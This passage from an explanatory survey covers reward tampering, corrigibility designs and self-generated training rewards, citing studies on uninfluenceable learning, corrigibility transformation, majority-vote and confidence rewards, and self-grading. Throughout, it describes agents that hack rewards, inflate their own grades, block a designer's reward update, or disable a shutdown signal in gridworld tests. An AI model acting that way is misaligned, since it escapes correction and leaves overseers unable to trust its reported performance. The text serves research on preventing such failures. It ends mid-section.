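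Under all three assumptions, a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. The result for TI-ignoring agents does not need the assumption about information, because these agents plan as though they would never see their future reward functions. Everitt and colleagues expect real systems to often violate the assumptions to some degree, and recommend judging the consequences case by case.

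### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

TI-ignoring agents accept corrections but do not plan for them. An agent could both accept and plan for corrections if it treated them as evidence about a fixed target. But like the value learners discussed earlier, it may influence the user's corrections so that they indicate a target that is easier to achieve.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines a condition that removes the incentive to alter the reward process. A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if facts about the world that the agent cannot change determine what it will learn. In the paper's example, an agent can ask a mother or a father which of two reward functions is right. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals what both already think.

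If the parents always disagree, and each is equally likely to favour either function, the agent has a 50% chance of hearing each answer whichever parent it asks. It therefore cannot shift the average result, so the process meets a weaker condition that the paper calls "unriggable". But the agent's choice of parent still determines which answer it gets, so the process is not uninfluenceable. If the agent could first overhear which parent favoured which function, it could also shift the average.

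Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that make learning uninfluenceable. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function Θ* itself. It never observes Θ*, but it updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem:

P(Θ* | data, actions) ∝ P(Θ*) × P(data | Θ*, actions)

The first factor on the right is the agent's prior, its belief before seeing any data. The second is the likelihood, the probability of the data if a given reward function were the intended one. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to Θ*, so by definition the agent cannot tamper with it. The user's data affects the agent's utility only through the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative. This result needs versions of the same three assumptions, applied to the data.

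In the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained a source that the learner knew to be unreliable, the learner would not change its beliefs based on what that source told it.

A direct learner must score each possible future by what it would have learned by the end of that future. An easy programming mistake is to score every future by the agent's present beliefs, which would make it a TI-ignoring agent again. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, and it gets +1 for each wanted object and −1 for each unwanted one. If it uses its present beliefs, pushing in either object has an expected value of 0, and asking the user first doesn't raise that value. If it uses what it would have learned, a future in which it asks first is worth 1 per step, because it then brings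 in the right object.

The second design uses a counterfactual reward function. The designer chooses a fixed, cautious policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that it would have had if it had followed that policy. To evaluate a plan, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It predicts the states and the user's updates that would follow from the plan.
2. It infers from them what the user is probably trying to achieve.
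3. It works out which updates the user would have made if the agent had followed the cautious policy instead.
4. It scores the states from step 1 with the reward function from step 3.

In the grid, the cautious policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that this policy would have led to a reward function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Avoiding the user or stepping on the parameter tiles does not change what the cautious policy would have led to. The agent's only reason to influence its actual reward function is to learn more about the counterfactual one.

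### What the learning designs cost

Both designs leave the agent with an incentive to gather information. This is usually welcome, since an agent should find out what its user wants. But the agent could also get this information by forcibly interrogating the user, which the diagrams don't distinguish from asking politely. The proofs rule out steering what the agent will learn, but they don't rule out using harmful means to learn it faster.

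Direct learning is also very sensitive to the prior and the likelihood. Suppose a user says that they want rocks, and the agent assumes that users report their wishes correctly 90% of the time. If the agent initially thought there was a 50% chance that the user wanted rocks, it now thinks there is a 90% chance. If it started at 1%, the probability rises only to about 8%, and the agent goes on collecting diamonds against the user's stated wishes. The designer has to specify the likelihood, because the agent never sees the intended reward and so can't check its inferences against experience. One proposal derives the likelihood from the assumption that users tend to choose actions that serve their goals, but this fails for data that the agent has corrupted, because that data no longer reflects the user's choices.

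Counterfactual reward functions avoid this problem if the agent can learn how the user makes updates and the user would behave the same way under the cautious policy. But the agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under that policy. This could exclude some of the most important corrections. For example, if a user changes the reward function because the agent broke something, and the cautious policy would have broken nothing, the counterfactual function omits the change.

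Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs. The agent would learn its reward function in an uninfluenceable way but, when planning, ignore any future change to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returned the current reward function, and the agent would have no incentive to resist. Both learning designs can take a lot of computation, and neither this combination nor any of its parts stops the agent from falsifying the reward function's inputs. Preventing that requires a separate remedy, such as belief-based rewards.

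### When the user changes too

These designs all treat the intended reward as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider people whose preferences change, partly because an AI system influences them. A designer then has to choose which of the person's reward functions, as well as which of the machine's, should be used to score future outcomes.

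In their example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The reward for the first exposure is −100 under Bob's original preferences, and the reward for each further exposure is +100 under his changed ones. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, as the standard agent's sum does, three exposures total 100, and exposing him is optimal in any run longer than two steps.

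Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences corresponds to optimising the current function. This protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, but if he already believes in them, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him believing. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the start and keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would later have questioned.

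They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Some lead to influence that people would not want, while others are so cautious that in many settings the only optimal behaviour is to do nothing. Even if a design keeps an agent from tampering with its reward function, designers must still decide whose judgement the function should reflect, and from what time.

### Screening what the agent learns from

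In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues present mathematical designs and name practical algorithms as the next step. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a practical algorithm for current-utility evaluation. Their method treats every new experience as a possible modification of the agent and checks whether the agent's current values favor learning from it.

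The agent stores past experiences for training and learns a model of its reward. When a new reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and the other without it, for 5,000 updates each in the gridworld tests. It then predicts how each copy would behave and scores both by the original agent's current estimates of reward and long-term value. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience. If those estimates are within ε of the true return, the method never accepts an experience that would lower the copy's true return by more than 2ε.

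One of the seven test environments is a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary learning agents exploited flaws of this kind. Averaged over ten runs, agents with the screening performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven environments. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the three robot-control tasks.

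The screening's contribution to this success is less clear. Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the reward model after its initial training and letting the agent learn from all its experience. This simpler method matched agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments, including rocks and diamonds. The screening made a clear difference in a task where the agent loses reward for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present, although the designer objects to the shortcut in either case. In that task, nine of ten runs with the frozen model did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward, while the screened agents did well.

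The method also needs initial data without reward hacking, so that the agent starts with roughly the right values. In one gridworld, agents without this data hacked the reward like ordinary agents, while 300 steps of it were enough to prevent hacking in every run. In the rocks and diamonds task, an early version failed once a rock was in the goal area. The agent could not push the rock out, so both copies got the same score from that point. The researchers therefore had to compare them from the start of the task.

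In these tests, the agent starts with good values and is then offered a corrupting experience, whereas in the grid of Everitt and colleagues it starts with bad values and needs correction. An agent that judges each lesson by its current values could reject that correction for the same reason a TI-considering agent avoids the user. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences.

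### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, addresses corrections directly, with a procedure that turns almost any goal into one that accepts updates. It first gives the agent a free option to refuse any update that arrives through an approved channel. The agent then has no reason to spend effort on blocking the channel. Next, it replaces the agent's reward. For each choice, the agent receives the total that it predicts it would get under the original goal if it refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ if it in fact accepts them:

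R = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ × [accepts]

Here Q is the predicted total after action a in state s, and the bracket is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. The discount factor for the new goal is 0, so only the present choice counts. Long-term consequences enter through Q.

For example, the faking summariser's designer is about to install the intended reward, and the summariser could block the update by using one step in which it earns no reward.

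| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fake and accept the update | 6.4 | 10 + δ |
| Fake and refuse the update | 10 | 10 |
| Block the update, then fake | 9 | At most 9 + δ |

Under the original goal, an agent would refuse the update if it could, and would block it if it could not refuse. Under the transformed goal, the agent does best to keep faking and accept the update when it comes. The transformation lets someone else replace a bad goal, though it does not improve the goal itself.

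Like the TI-ignoring agent, this one plans as if its goal would survive. It also needs a version of the state-based assumption, since the original goal must not value which goal the agent has. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the action can't raise that reward by changing the reward function.

Hudson tested the idea in a gridworld where the agent had to cross two tiles, each of which sent a shutdown signal with 90% probability. Only one tile was an approved shutdown channel, and the agent could disable either one by pressing a button. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted the approved shutdown 89% of the time in one version of the grid and 92% in the other, close to the maximum. Four other kinds of agent accepted it less than 10% of the time. One of these, which could not refuse a shutdown, learned to disable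 the approved signal in 63% of runs in one version and 80% in the other. When the approved tile was off from the start, agents with the transformed goal reached their target every time.

Giving agents a large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well in a second gridworld, where they collected fruit. But they often passed over ripe fruit beside them to look for the kind that would trigger an update. In a separate test, describing a transformed goal in the prompt also made language models much less likely to interfere with a monitor that could shut them down.

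The transformation discourages the agent from blocking an update only when blocking would lower the agent's utility. If the agent could disable the approved channel without losing utility, it would be indifferent between disabling it and leaving it open. Hudson therefore recommends building the channel so that disrupting it always lowers the agent's utility at least slightly.

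## Rewards computed from the agent's own beliefs and confidence

A designer can reward an agent based on its internal states, without needing an outside grader to judge its work. The agent might earn reward when its predictions fail, when they succeed, or when it is sure of its answers. Such rewards produce good work only if the internal state is a reliable sign of it.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

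An agent in a large maze may wander for a long time before it finds any reward. To make it explore, a designer can pay it for meeting things it cannot yet predict. In the simplest scheme, the agent predicts its next observation and earns the squared error:

r = (observation − prediction)²

The reward from an object fades as the agent learns how the object behaves, so the agent moves on to something new, much as the knowledge-seeking agents described earlier do. Schmidhuber's original 1991 version used prediction errors in this way, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Its main weakness, which soon emerged, is that some observations stay unpredictable however long the agent studies them. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25, so watching the screen gives a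 reward of 0.25 at every step. Suppose a new object gives a reward of 1 at first, and the reward halves at each later step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total reward is 2.5 for the screen and about 1.8 for the object, so the agent watches the screen.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018) reports that curiosity alone took agents through more than 11 levels of a Mario game. When curious agents played both sides of the tennis-like game Pong, they learned to keep the rally going. To test the "noisy-TV problem", the researchers put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the maze's reward consistently after long enough training. One kind of agent predicted only the features of the scene that help identify its own actions. This should filter out a television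 in the background, but here the picture depended on the agent's actions. The paper adds that a poor learning algorithm, or a view of only part of the environment, can cause the same trouble even when nothing is truly random.

An early remedy rewards the agent for reducing its prediction error. The agent then earns nothing from watching the random screen, because its error stays at 0.25. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new method of this kind and still calls robust exploration around such distractions an open problem. An agent that could edit its own predictor could also damage it and then collect reward for relearning what it had lost.

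### Minimising surprise and the dark room

The opposite goal comes from neuroscience. The free-energy principle, which Karl Friston developed, describes perception and action as ways of keeping surprise low. The surprise of an observation o, under a model m of the world, is

surprise = −log p(o | m)

Critics object that a creature whose goal is to reduce surprise should find a dark room and stay there, since nothing unpredictable happens in a dark room. The review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who takes the limited appeal of this choice as evidence that perception and action do more than reduce surprise.

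According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Friston and colleagues reply that the objection confuses two quantities. The first is H[S], the entropy of the creature's sensory states, which measures how much they vary and is close to zero in a dark room. The second is H[S | m], the long-run surprise given the creature's own model, which includes expectations about how its life normally goes. Suppose the model gives a 1% probability to being in the dark at any moment and 20% to a familiar lit scene. Darkness then carries 6.6 bits of surprise and the lit scene 2.3, so the creature leaves the room.

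This answers the objection only if the expectations last. A creature that learned freely from experience would come to expect the dark, and once it gave darkness a probability of 99%, each further moment of it would carry about 0.01 bits of surprise. The theory therefore relies on expectations that a stay in the room doesn't erase, such as an innate aversion to dehydration. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* calls these "prior preferences" and notes that a bat might well stay in the room.

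The reply saves the principle by including the creature's goals among its beliefs. A designer who built a machine this way would have to specify its goals as expectations. As with utility functions defined on actions, a suitable choice of expectations could make almost any behaviour optimal, so the instruction to minimise surprise determines very little about the machine's behaviour by itself.

### Paying a language model for confidence

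A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Developers often train models to reason by checking their final answers against a list of correct ones and rewarding the matches. Correct answers are expensive to collect, so researchers have tried computing the reward from the model's own probabilities instead.

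Let pₜ be the model's probabilities for token t of a response, T the number of tokens in the response and V the size of the vocabulary. One option is to reward low entropy, where entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread:

r = −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ), with H(p) = −Σ p(j) log p(j)

Another is self-certainty, the average distance of those probabilities from a uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same chance:

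r = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ), with KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ log(V × p(j))

With a vocabulary of four words, a single step would score as follows.

| Probabilities of the four words | Entropy reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.17 | 2.08 |

Both rewards rise as the model becomes more confident. The entropy reward can't exceed 0, but self-certainty grows without bound as the probabilities of unlikely words approach zero. Neither formula includes a term for whether the response is correct.

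*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes Intuitor, a training method whose only reward is self-certainty. The model writes seven solutions to each maths problem. The training program scores each one for self-certainty, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes solutions with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, after training on 7,500 maths problems.

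| Benchmark | Before training | Self-certainty as reward | Correct answers as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

On maths, rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers, and on code it worked better. Part of the benefit comes from learning to give a readable answer at all, which must explain much of the improvement in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Before training, it replied to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of GSM8K. After training, it solved 71.1%.

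Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring the responses with a frozen copy of the original model. Around the hundredth update, the model in training began to append a second, already solved problem to each answer. The frozen copy assigned high confidence to this easy extra text, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model in training scored its own responses.

The agent that writes summaries could game its reward in a similar way. Suppose its reward is the average probability it gives to the words it writes, and an honest summary averages 0.6. The agent could fake a better result, without tampering with a sensor or a grading program, by repeating a stock paragraph for every document. Its average would soon be close to 1, though the true quality would be 0.

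### Agreement with the majority

A model can also use its own most common answer as the answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced, the model answers the same question many times and the reward for a response y is

r(y) = 1 if y gives the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Suppose 70% of the samples give one answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens next. Let p be the share of the most common answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training continued with that answer as the label until it could gain nothing more, the new share would be

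p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the formula raises the majority answer's share from 70% to 86%, and repeating the process gives 95% and then 98%, whether or not that answer is correct. Each update in real training covers only part of this distance, but He and colleagues prove that the share converges to 100% as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update raises its share.

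| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.7 | 1 |
| Accuracy if the common answer is right | 70% | 100% |
| Accuracy if the common answer is wrong | 30% at most | 0% |

The reward follows the same path in both cases, so nobody watching it could tell them apart.

Taking more samples makes a majority vote more likely to pick the model's preferred answer, even if that answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors due to chance in the sampling from errors in the model's underlying preference. If a model has two possible answers and gives one of them 70% of the time, a vote among three samples picks the other 22% of the time. The paper's bound puts this figure below 8% for 33 samples and below 1% for 65.

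Even so, Zuo and colleagues report large gains. They trained models on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The method works partly because a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. Suppose that out of 100 samples, 17 give the same wrong answer, 5 are correct, and the other 78 are scattered over different wrong answers. Those 78 correctly get a reward of 0. But training removes this scatter. Once 90 of the samples give the same wrong answer, at least 90 of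 the rewards are wrong.

The gains also exceeded what the formula for a single problem allows. After training on problems from another competition, the AMC, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority votes. Training on some problems must therefore have changed the answers to others. He et al. observed this directly with an entropy-based reward. They trained a model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-scoring response was usually wrong. The model kept getting those problems wrong, but it began to solve two problems it hadn't trained on.

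### How the gains end

The best possible policy under a majority reward is to give the same answer to every question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and describes a model that learned to do nearly that. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems. Peak accuracy on separate test problems was about double the starting level for each set, and for two of the sets it matched training with correct answers. On the third, a harder set called DAPO with about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply just as the self-assigned reward jumped. The model then wrote near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

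Models sometimes still reason correctly after the collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that was asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. Its reward was 1 because every other sample also ended in 0. *Co-rewarding* (2025) finds that models performed about as well on other tasks after a majority-vote collapse as before it. Collapse under confidence or entropy rewards affected those tasks differently, because the model had concentrated its probability on a few tokens.

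He et al. compared five internal rewards on the model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made the model too brief, because a response of 10 tokens at 90% each has a probability of 35%, while one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.003%. The two entropy-based rewards average over tokens, and the model padded its text with repetition to raise the average. Tuning the settings of all five methods changed the timing of the decline but almost never prevented it. The most stable settings delayed it for about 1,000 updates.

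The number of training problems made a clearer difference. Majority-vote training stayed stable for 600 updates with 128 problems or fewer, but the model consistently learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Some of a model's parameters affect one problem's answer, and others push all answers the same way, such as a general leaning towards a certain number. In Ding's model each problem has two possible answers. With votes of three samples, the average push on a problem where one answer has probability p is

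F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive above 50% and negative below, so each problem drifts towards its current favourite. With N problems, each one gets only a 1/N share of the training and settles slowly, while the shared leaning collects a push from all of them. A small accidental leaning grows as long as most problems are undecided, with p between about 21% and 79%. It takes over if the number of problems exceeds roughly

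N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F))

where δ is the size of the accident, λ is how strongly the shared leaning affects each problem, and F* is about 0.096, the largest value F can take. For δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the limit is about 3,400 problems if each starts with a 70% favourite, and about 660 if each starts at 60%. A less certain model therefore collapses with fewer problems.

Ding tested the mechanism on a small network similar to a language model. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory was less good at predicting which runs would fail, partly because the links between problems change in strength during training.

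### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A higher benchmark score doesn't prove that the model learned anything about correctness from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer, and they reported gains on MATH-500.

| Reward used in training | Gain in percentage points |
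|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Majority-vote rewards beat coin-toss rewards by less than six points. This is partly because the model's starting score was well below what it could already achieve. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) finds that putting one worked example in the prompt raises the same model from 51.0% to 75.4% on this benchmark, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared starting scores in several papers with official or standardised ones, and argue that training should at least beat this kind of improvement.

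Memorization is another likely cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of them word for word. Meta's Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a benchmark newer than either model, both scored zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. The new problems also differ in kind from those in MATH-500, so novelty may not fully explain the different results. Memorization is also relevant to the best-known result for majority voting, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 problems from partial text.

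Random rewards can bring out memorised answers because of "clipping", a rule that limits how far one update may change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can move between 40% and 60%. A token at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which is impossible to reach, so the rule limits only how far its probability can fall. Random updates then tend to strengthen tokens that are already likely.

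Researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and notes that gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, and that Llama models improved little or got worse. It also cites evidence that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family do improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the outcome depends on how far a model's initial training has gone. Early versions barely respond to random rewards, while some runs from intermediate versions reach high accuracy.

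Intuitor compares better with a random-reward control than the MATH-500 figures suggest. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, self-certainty gave stable gains, while random rewards led to catastrophic collapse. Self-certainty also improved Llama and OLMo models.

### What has to stay true

An internal reward works only if the model's highest-scoring responses to a question are more likely to be correct than its other responses. For majority voting, the right answer must usually be the most common one. This relation must also hold throughout training, which makes high-scoring responses more frequent and can produce kinds of response that the model never gave before. For self-certainty, the relation held when the frozen copy began scoring but no longer held about a hundred updates later.

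*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) isolates the effect of wrong beliefs. Training on majority answers produced the familiar rise and collapse in performance, and the majority answers became steadily less accurate before the drop. When the researchers left out the problems with wrong majority answers, performance stayed stable. This identifies the wrong answers as the cause, but leaving them out isn't a practical fix because it requires knowing the right answers.

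Shafayat and colleagues tried remedies that need few or no correct answers. With correct answers for only 1% of the problems, they could tell when to stop training. Training only on the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities delayed the collapse without needing any correct answers. They also recorded the original model's majority answer to every problem and used these as a fixed answer key, which stabilised training and gave similar accuracy.

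A frozen model helped here, although one was easy to exploit in the Intuitor experiment. A stored answer doesn't change with what the model writes, so its errors can't spread. But a frozen confidence score still depends on the text, so the model being trained can learn to write text that the score rates too highly.

Newer safeguards include voting across reworded versions of a question and intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that these safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

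He and colleagues used the collapse to compare models. They trained seven models with majority voting and counted how many updates each lasted before fewer than 1% of its rewards were accurate. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers, so this test can help a developer choose which model to train. It needs no correct answers and used less than a fifth of the computation of full training runs.

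Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Sixty-four attempts at a maths problem may agree on a number, but 64 summaries of a document will probably all be different, so voting would not help identify the best one.

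## Models trained on grades they give themselves

A language model can grade summaries even when voting cannot identify the best one. Developers have turned these grades into training rewards in several ways, and the method largely determines whether the model learns to write better summaries or just to grade itself more generously.

### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting study the most direct arrangement, in which the model writes a response y and then a grade g between 0 and 1. Its action is the pair (y, g), and the implemented reward is the grade:

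R̃ = g

The intended reward R*(s, y) still depends on how good the response is for the prompt s. Choosing g = 1 is therefore the kind of faking covered by their wireheading dominance lemma, described earlier.

The lemma has a short proof. An agent that gives itself 1 at every step collects the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the agent instead begins with an honest step, which earns at most r, and does as well as possible afterwards. It then collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), the honest step costs it at least

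[1 + γ/(1 − γ)] − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

With γ = 0.9, a summariser that grades one summary at an honest 0.6 before it starts inflating gets 9.6 instead of 10.

The lemma predicts inflated grades but not bad work. An excellent summary with a grade of 1 earns as much reward as nonsense with a grade of 1, so the reward gives the model no incentive to write either well or badly.

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to decide whether a film review was positive, to do single-digit arithmetic, and to summarise a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

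- Control. The model gives no grade, and its reward is the true score.
- Honest. The model grades itself, but its reward is still the true score.
- Selfgrade. The model grades itself, and the grade is its reward.

The honest and selfgrade runs used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries.

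Inflation on summaries was still about 0.55 in the honest condition, so more than half of it appeared without being rewarded. ROUGE may explain part of this, because it gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the honest models inflated their grades very little or graded themselves too low. The selfgrade models inflated their grades on all three tasks, though by only about 0.20 on film reviews.

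Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating the grades it gave itself. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat good work and inflation as separate sources of reward. But the reward in this condition depended only on the grade, so a simpler explanation is that nothing in training made the model worse at arithmetic. The training method reinforces outputs that receive more reward than the recent average, so once every grade is 1, no output exceeds the average and the model stops learning.

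The experiment covers two models of modest size, three simple tasks and the easiest form of manipulation. Larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. In a forum post, *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the researchers say they do not consider this a huge concern at present, because developers usually curate self-evaluation data before training on it. They worry more about future systems that learn continuously without supervision. One of the researchers expected that two models grading each other would also inflate their grades, but had not tested it.

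### Ranking responses instead of paying for marks

Most training methods that use a model's own judgement do not let the model set its own score directly. An early example is *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human labels for harmful responses with a short list of written principles. A language model criticises and revises responses using these principles, and its feedback trains a separate reward model. The assistant then learns from that reward model, which stays fixed, so it can raise its score only by changing its responses.

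A fixed reward model cannot improve as the assistant does. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, therefore had one model do both jobs. They started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good responses and 1,630 examples of how to judge a response. Each round of training then had three steps:

1. The model writes four responses to each new prompt.
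2. It scores each response three times on a five-point scale, and the program averages the scores.
3. The program pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and trains the model to prefer the first.

Only the order of the scores matters. If the model added a point to every score, the pair would still contain the same two responses. If it gave every response full marks, they would all tie, and the program discards ties. A judge's bias therefore does harm only if it favours some responses over others.

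Over three versions of the model, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Blind comparisons by the researchers showed the same trend. The model also became slightly better at judging responses, ranking pairs as humans had 78.7% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end. But its own responses more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that judges tend to associate length with quality. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small.

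*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. The model compares pairs of its own judgements of the same response, and training makes the judgements it prefers more likely. Four rounds raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, corrected for length, from 22.9% to 39.4%. Training only the responses raised it to 35.5%.

Training now affected the grades too, and they rose. When two judgements gave different scores, the model preferred the more generous one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. After two rounds, the judge's average score for the original model's responses had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The whole increase was inflation, since these responses had not improved. This left less room to tell good responses from better ones, and the researchers trained only the model's responses in the last two rounds.

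### Favouring one's own work

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when judging. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues showed that leading models recognise and favour their own outputs. The bias was stronger where recognition was stronger, and fine-tuning increased both.

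Some early measurements did not separate bias from good judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model comparing its answers with those of a much weaker one may correctly prefer its own every time.

The bias persists under closer testing, though its size varies. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether judges simply favour text that they find predictable. It measures self-preference as a ratio, where a value above 1 means that a judge favours its own outputs. Among the outputs most predictable to the judge, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. For code that the judge recognised as its own, the ratio was 1.88.

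*Structured but Fragile* (2026) tested whether seeing its own name on a plan is enough to make a model favour it. Four commercial models assessed plans for defending computer networks after the researchers had swapped the names of the models that wrote them. Across 108 comparisons, seeing its own name on a plan did not, on average, change the score a model gave. The test covered only names, so a model might still favour its own writing style whatever name is on the plan.

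In self-rewarding training, the model writes every candidate response, so a bonus that the judge gives equally to all of them cancels out. But if the judge favours the responses most characteristic of the model, training would make the model's responses even more characteristic, whether or not its typical responses are good. Confidence rewards have a similar effect. A developer who used the same judge to compare the model with its competitors would also see an advantage that outside readers might not.

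### Scores that rise during revision

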